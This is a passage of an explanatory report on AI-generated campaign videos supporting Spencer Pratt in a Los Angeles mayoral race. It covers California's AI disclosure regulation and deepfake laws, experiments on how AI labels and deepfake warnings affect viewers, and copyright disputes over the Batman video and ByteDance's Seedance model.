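Before the Batman video appeared, the Fair Political Practices Commission's enforcement staff had received complaints about campaign advertisements with AI-altered images and no label. In April, the commission's lawyers drafted a regulation to explain what AB 2355 covers. The commission discussed the draft on May 14, nine days after Curran's post. As of that month, it had issued no formal violations.

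The lawyers also asked the ethics commissions of Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego for comments. Their staff generally said they had not yet run into specific problems with AI labels. In July a committee of the commission heard from campaign lawyers, a political strategist, the American Association of Political Consultants and the watchdog group Common Cause.

The final text, the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), is dated August 21. It treats AI media as falsely authentic, or as changing a reasonable person's understanding, if the media does any of the following:

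- gives an identifiable person invented words or actions;
- realistically shows a thing or event that was never real, or that looked different in reality;
- materially changes how an identifiable person looks or sounds compared with the original.

The first item is broad. The Batman video shows an identifiable Bass on a throne she never sat on, so a campaign that paid for such a video today would apparently have to label it, even though no sensible viewer would believe it. The mock Bass advertisement would also need a label if the campaign paid for it, both for its realistic scenes of things that never happened and for the embrace with Castro.

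The regulation exempts visual media that is "obviously an animation or a cartoon", an exception the April draft lacked. This should cover the cartoon of Bass in a rubbish bin. It probably does not cover Curran's big productions, which imitate filmed actors, though a lawyer could argue that an AI video of Batman is also animation.

A campaign fined over an obvious fantasy would have a stronger argument, because AB 2355 requires a label on wholly AI-generated media only if a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic, and a regulation can't rewrite the statute it interprets. Bainbridge and Norton acknowledge that other states' laws, and California's two blocked ones, refer to people saying or doing things they never said or did, while AB 2355 does not. The commission has in effect added that wording. If this were disputed, a court would have to decide whether the commission had interpreted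 the Legislature's test or replaced it.

Adam Silver, the commission's chair, thought the rule struck a good balance. In Campaigns & Elections' *California's Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (2026), he said that labeling every advertisement that used AI in any way would lead people to ignore the labels, but that reading the law too narrowly would withhold information the public expects. He saw nothing inherently bad about AI and compared deceptive uses of it to old-fashioned work in Photoshop.

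The commission's lawyers also proposed requiring committees to keep copies of all their advertisements, along with any real photographs, video or recordings they give to an AI system. Investigators could then compare the original with the result. This would help them identify an altered speech, but not check a supporter's video that a candidate reposts, because the committee would not have the source files.

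### The laws of September 2026

On September 19, about six weeks before the runoff, Newsom signed two bills on deceptive media. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) extends the 60-day rule until 2031 without changing its substance. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) reproduces the other bill, which rewrites AB 2839 in response to Mendez. That bill took effect immediately so that it would cover the November election.

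The new version applies for 30 days before an election instead of 120. It replaces the vague test of harm to a candidate's prospects with a requirement that the content matter to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election. People can no longer sue over a video merely because they received it. Most importantly for people like Kohls and Curran, satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire.

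If this version had been in force in the spring, its window would have opened on May 3, two days before Curran posted the Batman video. It could have protected Newsom as well as Bass, since it covers elected officials shown doing or saying something in connection with an election. But the Batman video would have been exempt as recognisable satire.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, two free-speech groups, opposed an earlier version of the bill when the Senate considered it in 2025. They argued that the Constitution protects parody "regardless of whether a person gets the joke", so whether a video needs a label should not depend on whether reasonable people get it. They also objected that the bill could punish people for republishing videos they had no part in making, as Pratt would be doing if he reposted a supporter's realistic fake. The Senate committee's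 staff doubted whether the new exception would be enough to save the law. They were right to be cautious, because a satirist whose work is realistic enough to confuse people still has to add a label or risk a lawsuit.

### Other states, the federal government and X

California is one of 29 states that restrict deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that the Los Angeles Times cited in May. Texas and Minnesota ban them for a set period before an election, and the other 27 require a label. Most of these laws rely on civil penalties, but some allow prosecution and prison sentences.

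State definitions differ in ways that would matter for videos like Curran's. Oregon's law covers a depiction that a reasonable person would believe shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, which excludes the Batman video. New York's law, passed in 2024, requires a label when someone knowingly distributes materially deceptive media in a political communication, but exempts satire and parody. A campaign running one AI advertisement in several states would need to check each state's definition, wording and dates. Mark Jablonowski, the progressive advertising executive, complained that the differing laws also make it hard for platforms to comply, and wanted clear national rules.

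There is no general federal rule on AI in political advertising. The Federal Communications Commission outlawed AI-generated voices in robocalls a month after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and the company that transmitted those calls agreed to pay $1 million. The Federal Election Commission regulates campaigns for Congress and the presidency, so it has no authority over a mayoral race. It declined to write rules on AI, and as of August 2026 it had been without enough members to act for more than a year.

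The remaining rules were those of X, where the Pratt videos got much of their audience. X's policy on synthetic media has long targeted posts that could deceive people and cause harm, but it generally allows memes and satire unless they create significant confusion about whether the material is authentic. Under that policy, the banquet scene was acceptable, but an invented confession by Bass would not have been. California could not make X enforce the policy, because X had helped defeat AB 2655 in court. That law would have required large platforms to act.

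## What AI labels do to viewers

Mike Murphy complained that the Pratt videos had no AI label, and Wendy Carrillo wants California's label law to cover supporters' videos that a campaign shares. Both assume that a label would do viewers some good. A label could affect viewers in at least four ways:

- It can correct a false belief, such as that Senator Jon Ossoff really said he had only seen a farm on Instagram.
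- It can make people trust the message less, whether or not the message is true.
- It can make them think less of the candidate or group behind the video.
- It can make videos without a label look more authentic than they are.

An AI label has few false beliefs to correct in the Batman video, because hardly anyone thinks that Karen Bass really wore Joker make-up to preside over a banquet. The label's other effects can occur even if nobody is fooled. Someone who knows the banquet is invented may still like Pratt less after reading that AI made the video, and may view the next video in the feed differently.

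### The consultants' experiment

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested labels on a campaign advertisement. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) announced a March session on the results and called the work the first controlled study of its kind led by practitioners.

The researchers made two versions of a mock advertisement in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and criticises his opponent. Both used the same script, but one contained no AI material, while the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

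Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the label appeared. Viewers also paid closer attention, apparently because they had started looking for faults. The label increased distrust even when the ad contained no AI material. People who knew less about AI lost more trust than those who knew it well.

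Neither Campaigns & Elections nor FiftyPlusOne, which also summarised the study, reports how many people took part or how far approval fell. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the drop was a serious problem for campaigns or a small dip that lasted a few seconds. The AAPC has an interest in the result because its members make the advertisements that would carry the labels.

Viewers had good reason to trust the conventional advertisement less, because its label said it "has been manipulated" and they had no way of knowing the label was false. The finding shows that a label alone can reduce trust in an advertisement, even one without AI material, but not that viewers respond irrationally to accurate labels.

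The researchers chose the wording because it was the most generic that any state required, but "manipulated" is not a neutral word. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes earlier research in which people took "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. The word "manipulated" may therefore account for some of the lost approval. California's 60-day rule also requires that word, but AB 2355 does not.

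Larger type reduced trust, and many viewers didn't notice the label in smaller type. A campaign required to use a label therefore has a reason to make it tiny, as the Republican Senate committee did in its James Talarico video.

### Labels and persuasion

A label can lower approval of an advertisement without making it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a short argument for it. Few people hold firm views on the four policies, which included paying college athletes and importing prescription drugs.

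OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The increase differed by 0.11 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the AI label weakened the arguments, it probably reduced their effect by less than a fifth. Participants who saw the AI label found the message about as accurate as the others did and were about as willing to share it.

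This seems to contradict the consultants' study, but the labels were very different. The label "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. The messages were also reasoned arguments, which a reader can assess without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that labels might weaken AI content more when it relies on vivid images and personal stories. The Batman video has many vivid images and almost no argument, so their result may not apply to it.

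Two other experiments suggest that the kind of message matters. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of it. Those who found out only afterwards lost trust in the institution that had published it. But TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that none of four label formats, tested on 900 Americans, reduced the performance of a well-made commercial. Viewers may be warier of AI in messages from health authorities and politicians than in commercials.

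### Warnings about a deepfake

A warning that a video is a deepfake tells viewers more than an AI label does, because it also implies that the events in it are false. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky's experiments with John Carter, the fictional official who appears to confess to taking a bribe, showed that even this leaves some of the video's influence in place. Their second experiment also compared the specific warning with a generic one, which only asked people to be aware that deepfake videos exist. Some participants saw a real recording of the confession instead of the deepfake. This table shows how many in each group judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason:

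| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group, which could not hear the confession, the figure was 10.4%. Each of the other groups had only 34 to 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The specific warning helped most, but nearly half of the people who received it still relied on the deepfake. When it was wrongly applied to a real confession, it made people less likely to believe the confession. The generic warning did not make participants more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less willing to find Carter guilty, even when the recording was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they seem to spread suspicion without helping people direct it at the right videos.

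In the first experiment, participants also rated Carter's fitness for public office on a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers meant less suitable. People who saw the deepfake after a specific warning rated him 1.45, compared with 0.13 in the control group. Fitness for office is closer than guilt to what voters judge, though Carter was a stranger to the participants.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,250 people in Britain in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a fictional local politician of being the driver. A warning beforehand said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. The warning again reduced the video's effect on ratings of guilt but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment,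 some participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the effect.

The researchers suggest that people dislike unexplained events. If the politician was not driving, nobody knows who was, so the false accusation remains the only answer. Viewers of the Batman video do not need to explain a food fight that never took place. The warning in the study also appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which makes it much harder to miss than a line of text in a social media feed.

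A fuller explanation may work better than a warning. In an experiment with 443 participants, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) showed that homemade deepfakes could give people false memories of invented political scandals, and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But in a study that Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation. Fact-checkers rarely get the full attention that participants give a researcher explaining an experiment.

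### Whether candidates pay a price

In 2024, Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested two AI label wordings, taken from state laws, on about 1,000 people. The labels hurt candidates who used generative AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* also covered the study, which found that a labelled attack advertisement could backfire on its sponsor. A candidate who fears losing votes may therefore leave a label off or avoid AI altogether.

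In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) found no such penalty for parties. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents in June 2024. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, some read the same about Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side saw the conduct as a breach of campaign norms, but they did not rate their party significantly lower than the control group did. Independents also did not mark down either party.

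The experiment tested news about AI, with no video or label, and asked about parties that most Americans had formed opinions of long ago. Opinions of a first-time candidate are probably easier to change, which may be why Brennen's team found a penalty. Pratt was somewhere in between because he was new to politics, but many voters already knew him from television and his party was unpopular in the city.

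In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive campaign uses of AI increased support for a complete halt to the technology's development and use. Among people who had read about such uses, 38% supported a halt, compared with 29% of the control group.

Experts disagreed about what such findings meant for Pratt. In *AI-generated pro-Spencer Pratt mayoral campaign videos point to a new political reality*, the conservative political technologist Eric Wilson said campaigns had to weigh better storytelling against a loss of trust. Samuel Woolley, who studies technology and manipulation at the University of Pittsburgh, doubted that the risk of a backlash was high enough for campaigns to discourage their supporters. An unlabelled fan-made video gave Pratt the storytelling without any penalty that a label would have brought.

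### What happens to the videos without a label

Labels on some AI videos may lead people to assume unlabelled ones are real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested this in two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended. They also reduced belief in the posts, even when the claims were true, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic.

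Labels appear to have a small effect on how viewers see unlabelled images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed people in Germany mock Instagram posts. Seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about a fifth the size of the drop in apparent authenticity that a label caused for the image carrying it. Both studies used still images, so the effect may differ for video.

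A law that covers a campaign's paid advertisements but not supporters' posts would produce this mixture of labelled and unlabelled material. But American voters currently see so few labels that they have little reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected posts by candidates across the country from 2023 to 2025. They examined 505 posts on X with images that their software had identified as AI-generated, and found that neither the candidate nor the platform had labelled any of them.

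Some of those images were probably not AI-generated. In a test on 340 images, half of them real, the software wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones. It flagged only 6.1% of the images in the candidates' X posts, so false alarms could account for many of the 505. Still, none of the 505 was labeled, which suggests that labels are very rare.

### A label on the Batman video and the mock advertisement

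The table applies these results to two of the Pratt videos. The entries are predictions, because none of the experiments used either video.

| What an AI label might change | Batman video | Mock Bass advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the scenes are real | Hardly at all | Slightly, for viewers who take the residents for real people |
| Belief about who made the video | No | No |
| Trust in the message | Possibly lower | Possibly lower |
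| Opinion of the apparent sponsor | Possibly lower for Pratt | Possibly lower for Pratt, or for Bass if viewers think the video is hers |

A label on the Batman video would mostly affect viewers' attitudes. They might think less of the attack on Bass, or of Pratt for sharing it, but their beliefs about her would not change. Supporters who enjoyed the video because it was AI-generated might even like it more.

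Viewers could mistake the mock advertisement for a real one from Bass's campaign, because it is designed to look like one. A standard AI label would not correct this mistake, since her campaign could also have used AI. A viewer who missed the joke might conclude from the label that Bass had used AI to make a bizarre advertisement, and any penalty would then wrongly fall on her. A notice in the video itself, such as "Parody, not from the Bass campaign", would correct the mistake even in copies without Pratt's caption.

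AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, a professional standard for campaign consultants, comes close to this distinction. It asks whether a video makes an argument or manufactures evidence:

1. Does the content imply a factual claim, for example that someone said something or was somewhere? If not, it needs no label.
2. Is there independent evidence for the claim? If so, the maker should cite it, and a label is optional.
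3. Is the content itself standing in as proof? If so, nobody should distribute it, with or without a label. If the answer is uncertain, it needs a label that explains what is real.

The Batman video should pass at the framework's first question, since clearly stylised content is exempt. The framework's separate list of examples is stricter and forbids synthetic audio of words an opponent never said, which would rule out Bass's lines if applied literally. The mock advertisement is less certain because its apparent origin is a false factual claim. Viewers who recognise the parody will not believe that claim, but a campaign unsure whether viewers would recognise it could add a label.

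The framework recommends replacing "AI-generated" with terms such as "Dramatization", "Simulated" and "Synthetic voice", placed in the same frame as the content so that they survive resharing. These terms tell viewers more, although "Dramatization" would still not tell them who made the mock advertisement. The AAPC calls them labels that work, but the experiment that Campaigns & Elections described tested only the generic wording, so their effect on trust has not yet been shown.

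### The right to know

Labels can be justified even if they don't change opinions. People who want advertisements to name their sponsors usually argue that voters are entitled to know who is trying to influence them, whether or not the information affects their votes. The AI label that Gallegos and colleagues tested succeeded by that standard, because 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it, even though it had no measurable effect on their views.

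Voters may also care about AI for reasons unrelated to deception. A camera operator in Los Angeles who has lost work may want to know whether a candidate's favourite film employed a crew. She may already suspect that the Batman video did not, but a more realistic video would be harder to judge.

Labels can reduce belief in true messages as well as false ones. A candidate who discloses using AI to make an accurate advertisement about rents could lose credibility for the disclosure alone. Plain wording would probably reduce this harm, and "manipulated" is a poor choice for a notice meant to inform people. The risk is easier to justify for a realistic clip of an opponent than for a cartoon of a rubbish bin.

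An AI label also cannot satisfy the whole right to know, because it doesn't show who paid for a video, which is what Murphy wanted to know. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that campaigns report their spending on AI, which would help with official advertisements. But free tools leave no expense to report, and of the 129 candidates in their data who reported paying for AI, only four paid for tools that can produce images or graphics. Pratt's accounts would not show what an independent filmmaker spent on software, or whether somebody else had paid the filmmaker. A full notice on the Batman video would have named Charles Curran and any financier, as well as disclosing the use of AI.

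## Objections that do not depend on deception

The Batman video gave people reasons to object whether or not viewers believed what they saw. It showed a crowd throwing tomatoes at Karen Bass, Charles Curran made it without a film crew, and its hero belonged to Warner Bros., which owns DC Comics. An opening notice naming Curran, his software and any financier would not have changed these facts.

### Violence and demeaning imagery

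Bass told CNN in mid-May that the videos were fiction, but that their "violent turn" now worried her. When the interviewer, Elex Michaelson, asked whether she meant the tomatoes, she said they "look like blood", according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Spencer Pratt’s Dem Opponent Claims She’s Scared Over ‘Violent’ Videos*. She also mentioned a scene of her and Gavin Newsom drowning in a reservoir. This was probably a reference to the Santa Ynez Reservoir in Pacific Palisades, which was empty for repairs when the fire broke out.

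She also said that hateful messages that "demonize people" provoke people who are unstable and so put others in danger. With an audience of millions, a video could endanger Bass even if it provoked very few of the people who watched it.

Pratt answered on the same programme a week later. Mediaite's *Spencer Pratt Mocks LA Mayor’s Concern Over His ‘Violent’ AI Vids* quotes him as calling her worry "the funniest thing I've ever heard" because, in his view, she had let a dozen people die in the fire. This criticises her priorities but doesn't answer her claim, since somebody could still attack a mayor who had handled a fire badly. He also said he had bought a gun because of death threats, so he took this kind of danger seriously when he was the target.

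Some research indirectly supports Bass. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that even mildly violent metaphors, such as a politician's promise to "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. The psychologists Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau found that people who regard a group as less than fully human are more willing to support harsh treatment of it. But supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and Kteily and Bruneau studied attitudes to whole groups, such as Muslims, rather than to an individual politician shown in clown make-up. Bass did not name any threat that the videos had prompted.

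Of the two scenes she cited, the drowning in the reservoir supports her case much better, because it depicts a killing, even if as a joke. In the other, Curran's crowd throws tomatoes at Bass, an old way of mocking bad actors, and the scene turns into a food fight with dance music.

Caricature has been this harsh for centuries, and American law protects it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for a magazine that had printed a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The opinion mentioned an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass. Under that ruling, public figures can't win damages for the distress a caricature causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. Incitement is also hard to prove, because the speaker must intend to cause imminent lawbreaking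 and be likely to succeed. Bass would have lost on either ground, although the videos could be lawful and still reckless.

Women's March Action, a group that had endorsed Bass, made a broader charge. The Miami Herald reported that the group planned a press conference to condemn "racist, misogynistic and violent political tactics" against Bass, the city's first female mayor. The group was objecting to other online attacks as well as the AI imagery, so its charge is hard to test against any one video.

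Racist imagery can do harm without deceiving anyone. When Donald Trump circulated a video of Barack and Michelle Obama as dancing apes, the California Legislative Black Caucus condemned it as part of a tradition of propaganda that goes back to slavery. The Joker has no comparable history, and Curran gave Newsom, who is white, a role as degrading as Bass's. But Joker make-up had caused the same argument in 2009, when critics disagreed about whether posters in Los Angeles showing Obama as the Joker above the word "socialism" were racist.

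The last image of the mock Bass advertisement, her embrace with Fidel Castro, lends some support to the charge of misogyny. Sexual humiliation is a common way to attack women in politics. The Markup (2024) reported on a study that found sexually explicit deepfakes of one in six congresswomen. The Castro image is mild by comparison, but Pratt's campaign apparently made it, so he could not easily dismiss it as a fan's bad taste.

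The defence that caricature has always been cruel works best when the target is powerful. Bass ran the city and could reply on CNN, but the homeless people and drug users shown menacing mothers and children in several of the videos had no such opportunity. Pratt himself called homeless people "zombies", according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Neither Bass nor Women's March Action seems to have emphasised this portrayal, although these people had less protection from an angry viewer than a mayor does.

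Bass told CNN that the superhero theme also bothered her. She said voters were upset and that a candidate who casts himself as Batman "plays into people's desperation" by offering them a superhuman rescuer. Karen North, the digital media scholar, partly agreed, telling the Southern California News Group that stories about heroes and villains are "very easy to agree with". Candidates have long presented themselves as rescuers, though, and Pratt had policies that voters could examine.

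### Film jobs

Raman objected that AI was devastating Hollywood jobs and that Pratt was promoting "the very technology replacing the workers he claims to care about". Film and television professionals made her own videos, and she told FOX 11 that her campaign was "proud of that difference" (*Spencer Pratt reposting AI-generated videos during LA mayoral race*).

Because Meghan Daum had endorsed Pratt, her version of the complaint is harder to dismiss as campaigning. She told the Los Angeles Times in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* that using AI could put off voters in a town where so many film workers had lost jobs to it.

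Film work in Los Angeles had declined as productions moved to places with lower costs and better tax breaks, and as streaming companies cut back after years of heavy spending. FilmLA, which handles the region's film permits, counted about 6% fewer days of location shooting in 2024 than in 2023, even though strikes had closed much of the industry for half of 2023. AI was not the main cause of the decline at first, because generative video models could not yet replace a film crew in 2024.

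The best-known estimate of AI's own effect on entertainment jobs comes from a January 2024 report by CVL Economics, a consulting firm that surveyed 300 entertainment executives for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups. Three-quarters of the executives said AI had already helped their divisions cut or merge jobs. The firm predicted that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. The forecast was based on the executives' expectations, and the groups that paid for it had reason to be worried. But the executives answered more than two years before ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, the model Curran used, and they may have underestimated AI's effect.

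Seedance, ByteDance's video model, made the fear of job losses more concrete. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post in which the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson shared a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said it came from "a 2 line prompt". The next month two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, urged ByteDance to shut the model down, calling it a threat to the "economic livelihoods of our creative community" in Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). Neither the senators nor Raman gave a count of jobs already lost.

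The Pratt videos probably replaced very little paid work. Without AI, Curran would have made something smaller or nothing, rather than hire several hundred extras and a costume department to support a candidate for mayor. Pratt's campaign still filmed its most popular advertisement, the one with the Airstream trailer, in the ordinary way. Raman's complaint is stronger as an objection to the publicity the videos gave AI filmmaking. They showed millions of people, some of whom buy advertising, that one filmmaker could produce something close to a studio's movie trailer in days.

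Others saw benefits in such videos. Rick Klein of ABC News told Haskell that a supporter's own video can seem "more authentic" to voters who grew up with user-generated content. Daum said people had told her that AI videos could excite people who had never voted, and she conceded, "That may be true." The French filmmaker Kévin Mendiboure used AI to make a film he had been unable to make for ten years, so some AI productions are works that would not otherwise exist.

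Pratt's race is a weak example of cheap tools helping outsiders, however. Curran was an experienced director, Damilare Sonoiki had written for *The Simpsons*, and Pratt had more than a million followers before he ran. The tools let skilled people do more on their own, but an unknown candidate with the same software would still have needed a good writer and an audience.

### Parody, satire and Batman

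Copyright law is a more definite obstacle, because a character's owner can sue even when a video is obviously a joke. American courts protect distinctive characters as well as whole films, and in 2015 a federal appeals court extended that protection to the Batmobile. Batman's copyright expires in 2035, according to *Holy Fair Use, Batman* (Kim and Friedland, 2024). Disney controls Darth Vader and Thanos through its ownership of *Star Wars* and Marvel.

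Anyone who uses copyrighted material without permission can argue fair use, but a political purpose alone does not make the use fair. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the new work, the nature of the original, how much of the original the new work uses, and the effect on the market for the original.

In copyright law, whether borrowing counts as fair use depends in large part on what the new work mocks. A parody comments on the work it borrows from, while satire uses a borrowed work to mock something else. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Justice David Souter wrote that parody "needs to mimic an original to make its point", while satire "can stand on its own two feet" and so has to justify its borrowing. The Court ruled that a commercial parody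 could be fair use and sent the case back to the lower courts.

Two later cases involved political candidates. In *Henley v. DeVore* (2010), Judge James Selna, of the federal district that includes Los Angeles, ruled against Charles DeVore, a Republican Senate candidate in California who had rewritten two songs recorded by Don Henley to mock Democrats. "All She Wants to Do Is Dance" became "All She Wants to Do Is Tax". In *Grant v. Trump* (2024), a judge in the Southern District of New York ruled against Trump over an animated video attacking Joe Biden that used Eddy Grant's "Electric Avenue".

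| Work | What it borrowed | Whom or what it mocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Live Crew's "Pretty Woman" | Roy Orbison's song | The song itself | Could be fair use |
| DeVore's campaign videos | Two songs recorded by Don Henley | Barack Obama, Nancy Pelosi and Barbara Boxer | Infringement |
| Video on Trump's account | Eddy Grant's recording | Joe Biden | Infringement |
| Batman video | Batman, the Joker and a Calvin Harris song | Bass and other Democrats | No known lawsuit |

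The Batman video is satire in this sense. It mocks Bass and Newsom and uses Batman to make Pratt look heroic. Curran could argue that he commented on *The Dark Knight Rises* by reversing its plot so that the rebels were the heroes. But the video does not comment on the film's politics, and most viewers would not have noticed the reversal. The *Star Wars* video is even harder to defend as parody, since it uses the films' simple conflict between good and evil unchanged.

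Curran's best fair use argument would be that a 99-second video about the mayor of Los Angeles won't reduce the audience for the next Batman film. A studio could reply that it also sells licences to use its characters, and Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes that Disney has licensed its characters to OpenAI. Curran would probably have lost, though fair use cases are hard to predict.

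The song may have been a bigger risk than the costume. The video's food fight is set to Calvin Harris's "Feel So Close", and unless someone had a licence, this is very similar to the use of "Electric Avenue" that Grant sued Trump over. When Trump tried to have that suit dismissed in 2021, the judge said the animation's maker had copied the music to make the animation more entertaining, without parodying or transforming the music (TorrentFreak, 2021). Pratt's own parody of the "Fresh Prince" theme is closer to DeVore's songs, because it reworks a tune to address a different subject.

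*Grant v. Trump* is also the nearest precedent for Pratt's repost. A supporter had posted the Biden video, and Trump's social media director found it there and put it on Trump's account after speaking to him, according to *Trump's Tweet Infringed the Song "Electric Avenue"* on Eric Goldman's blog. Loeb & Loeb (2024) report that the video drew more than 13.7 million views and that the campaign ignored a letter from Grant's lawyer. Section 230 might have protected Pratt against a claim over a supporter's deepfake, but it does not cover copyright. His defence would be stronger if he only pressed X's repost button, which displays the original post, than if he uploaded a new copy.

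A copyright owner can also act much faster than a politician. Bass would have had to persuade a judge that the Batman video was deceptive, whereas Warner Bros. could have sent X a takedown notice. Platforms usually remove the material promptly because they otherwise risk liability. If Curran had objected, X would normally have waited at least ten working days before restoring the video, and he had posted it only four weeks before the primary. The EFF criticised the DeVore ruling, arguing that the court had used copyright to block "core political speech" because of a misguided distinction between parody and satire. The criticism is persuasive as far as the characters go, because Batman's familiarity makes him useful in an argument about somebody else.

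### The studios and Seedance

Neither Warner Bros. nor Disney appears to have complained publicly about Curran's videos. Since February they had been in dispute with ByteDance over Seedance.

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter within days of Seedance 2.0's release, and Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony soon followed. On February 20 the Motion Picture Association sent its own, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) described the letter as the association's first to a major AI firm.

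Warner Bros. complained to ByteDance specifically about videos of Batman and Superman, but it did not blame the people who made them. The studio wrote that users "are not the ones at the root cause of the infringement", because Seedance came "pre-loaded" with its characters, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*. This helps explain why the studio left Curran alone three months later, though its letter to ByteDance did not give him permission. AI companies tend to put more of the responsibility on users. Midjourney, an image-generation company that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing, argues that it can't actively police its tens of millions of users, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports.

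By mid-February, ByteDance had promised to stop Seedance from generating famous characters. Darth Vader was among those the studios had complained about, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Curran still cast Bass as Vader in May. The new safeguards may have been weak, or he may have made those shots with Kling, the other Chinese model he is said to use.

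The dispute ended without a trial on August 17, when ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed a memorandum on copyright safeguards for Seedance and its companion model for still images, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). ByteDance said that newer versions had stronger protections. If they work, supporters will not be able to use Seedance to portray a candidate as a famous character such as Batman.

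Studios also choose which users to pursue. Warner Bros. had a YouTube critic's review of *The Batman* taken down and later countersued him, according to The Express Tribune's *Warner Bros countersues YouTube critic over ‘The Batman’ review dispute* (2026). But it had asked YouTube for the ad revenue from fake, AI-assisted *Superman* trailers instead of having them removed, according to The A.V. Club's *Studios are reportedly profiting off of fake AI trailers on YouTube*. The pro-Pratt Batman video offered the studio little money, and a takedown during a mayoral race would have brought accusations of censorship from Pratt's supporters, including the owner of X.

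## Whether the videos won votes

The Batman video appears to have stayed online for the whole four weeks before the primary. Pratt came third with 25.5% of the vote. This result does not show whether the AI-generated videos helped him, because he might have done better or worse without them.

Popular videos can get a candidate noticed, bring in money and followers, make his existing supporters more enthusiastic, and win him votes he would not otherwise have had. The first three can happen largely among people outside Los Angeles. There is some evidence that Pratt's videos did each of those three, but very little that they won him new votes. The one poll taken just before the Batman video suggests that he already had most of his eventual support.

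### Attention, money and enthusiasm

Voters certainly got to know Pratt that spring. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll shows Bass, Raman and Pratt in tight race for mayor* (2026) compares two surveys by the Institute of Governmental Studies at the University of California, Berkeley (Berkeley IGS). More than half of likely voters had no opinion of him in March, and fewer than a fifth had none by late May. Most of those who made up their minds disliked him:

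| Likely voters' view of Pratt | March 9–15 | May 19–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 17% | 25% |
| Unfavourable | 28% | 57% |
| No opinion | 55% | 18% |

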